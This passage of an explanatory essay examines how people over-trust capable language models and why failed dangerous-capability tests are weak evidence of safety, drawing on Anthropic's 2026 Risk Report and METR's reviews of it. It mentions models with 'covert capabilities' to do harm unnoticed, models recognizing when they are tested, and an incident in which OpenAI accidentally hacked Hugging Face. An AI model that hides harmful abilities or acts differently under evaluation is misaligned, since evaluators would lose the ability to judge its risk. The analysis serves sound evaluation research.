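People make similar forecasts informally whenever they see a model do something well and decide what else to trust it with. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about a model's answer to one question after seeing it get another right or wrong. The examples covered 79 tasks from two benchmarks.

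People generalized from a model's answers in consistent ways that a program could learn to predict, but the models' successes and failures didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People give a weak model few questions because its mistakes are obvious. When a strong model answers a difficult question well, they also trust it with questions that seem easier, and it gets some of those wrong.

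These results come from older models, and errors on easy questions have become rarer since. The more recent biology trial suggests that expectations of AI can differ from experience with it. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less confident that it did.

### When safety rests on failed tests

In a test of dangerous abilities, a failure needs more explanation than a pass. If a model breaks into a test computer, the tester has good reason to be careful with it, even without knowing how it found the weakness. Burnham says cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably "already ringing alarm bells" before the 2026 incident in which OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A pass can be false, for example if the model remembered the solution, but acting on a false pass mostly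 causes unnecessary caution, while trusting a false failure could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task, and the testers read the transcripts. A necessary tool was missing in 20 attempts, the model refused in 15, and it misread the instructions in 5. In the last 10, it had everything it needed but chose a method that couldn't work. The score is 0% whatever the causes, but only the last 10 attempts are much evidence that the model lacks the ability. In the other 40, someone could supply the tool, rewrite the instructions or find a way around the refusals.

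This problem affects the safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the danger that the company's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The limitations it lists include that Anthropic may underestimate how strong these capabilities are and how often models recognize tests.

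METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

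An argument that a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause harm depends on what the model fails to do and why. The argument gets weaker with every improvement in the model, and it can be wrong even without any improvement if the model failed because of problems with the tests.

Such a limit is hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to focus on. Clearer instructions or a second attempt might fix the first weakness. The second looks more like a real limit on the model's research ability, though that would need to be tested by giving it guidance on which measures to choose.

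More scores don't solve this problem. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, its main evidence included the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, supplied by Anthropic, along with a questionnaire and an interview. Scores like these can show whether a model fits the trend set by earlier ones, but not whether a better prompt would fix a particular failure. Small mistakes can also change a judgment when a model is close to a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was low as of July, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

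A failure that persists despite thorough elicitation is better evidence of a real limit, but even that limit may not last after release. Burnham points out that tests before release can't bound what a model can do if it learns from repeated attempts while people are using it. Epoch AI looks for this kind of learning by having models play a long strategy game repeatedly, and so far the models have improved little or not at all.
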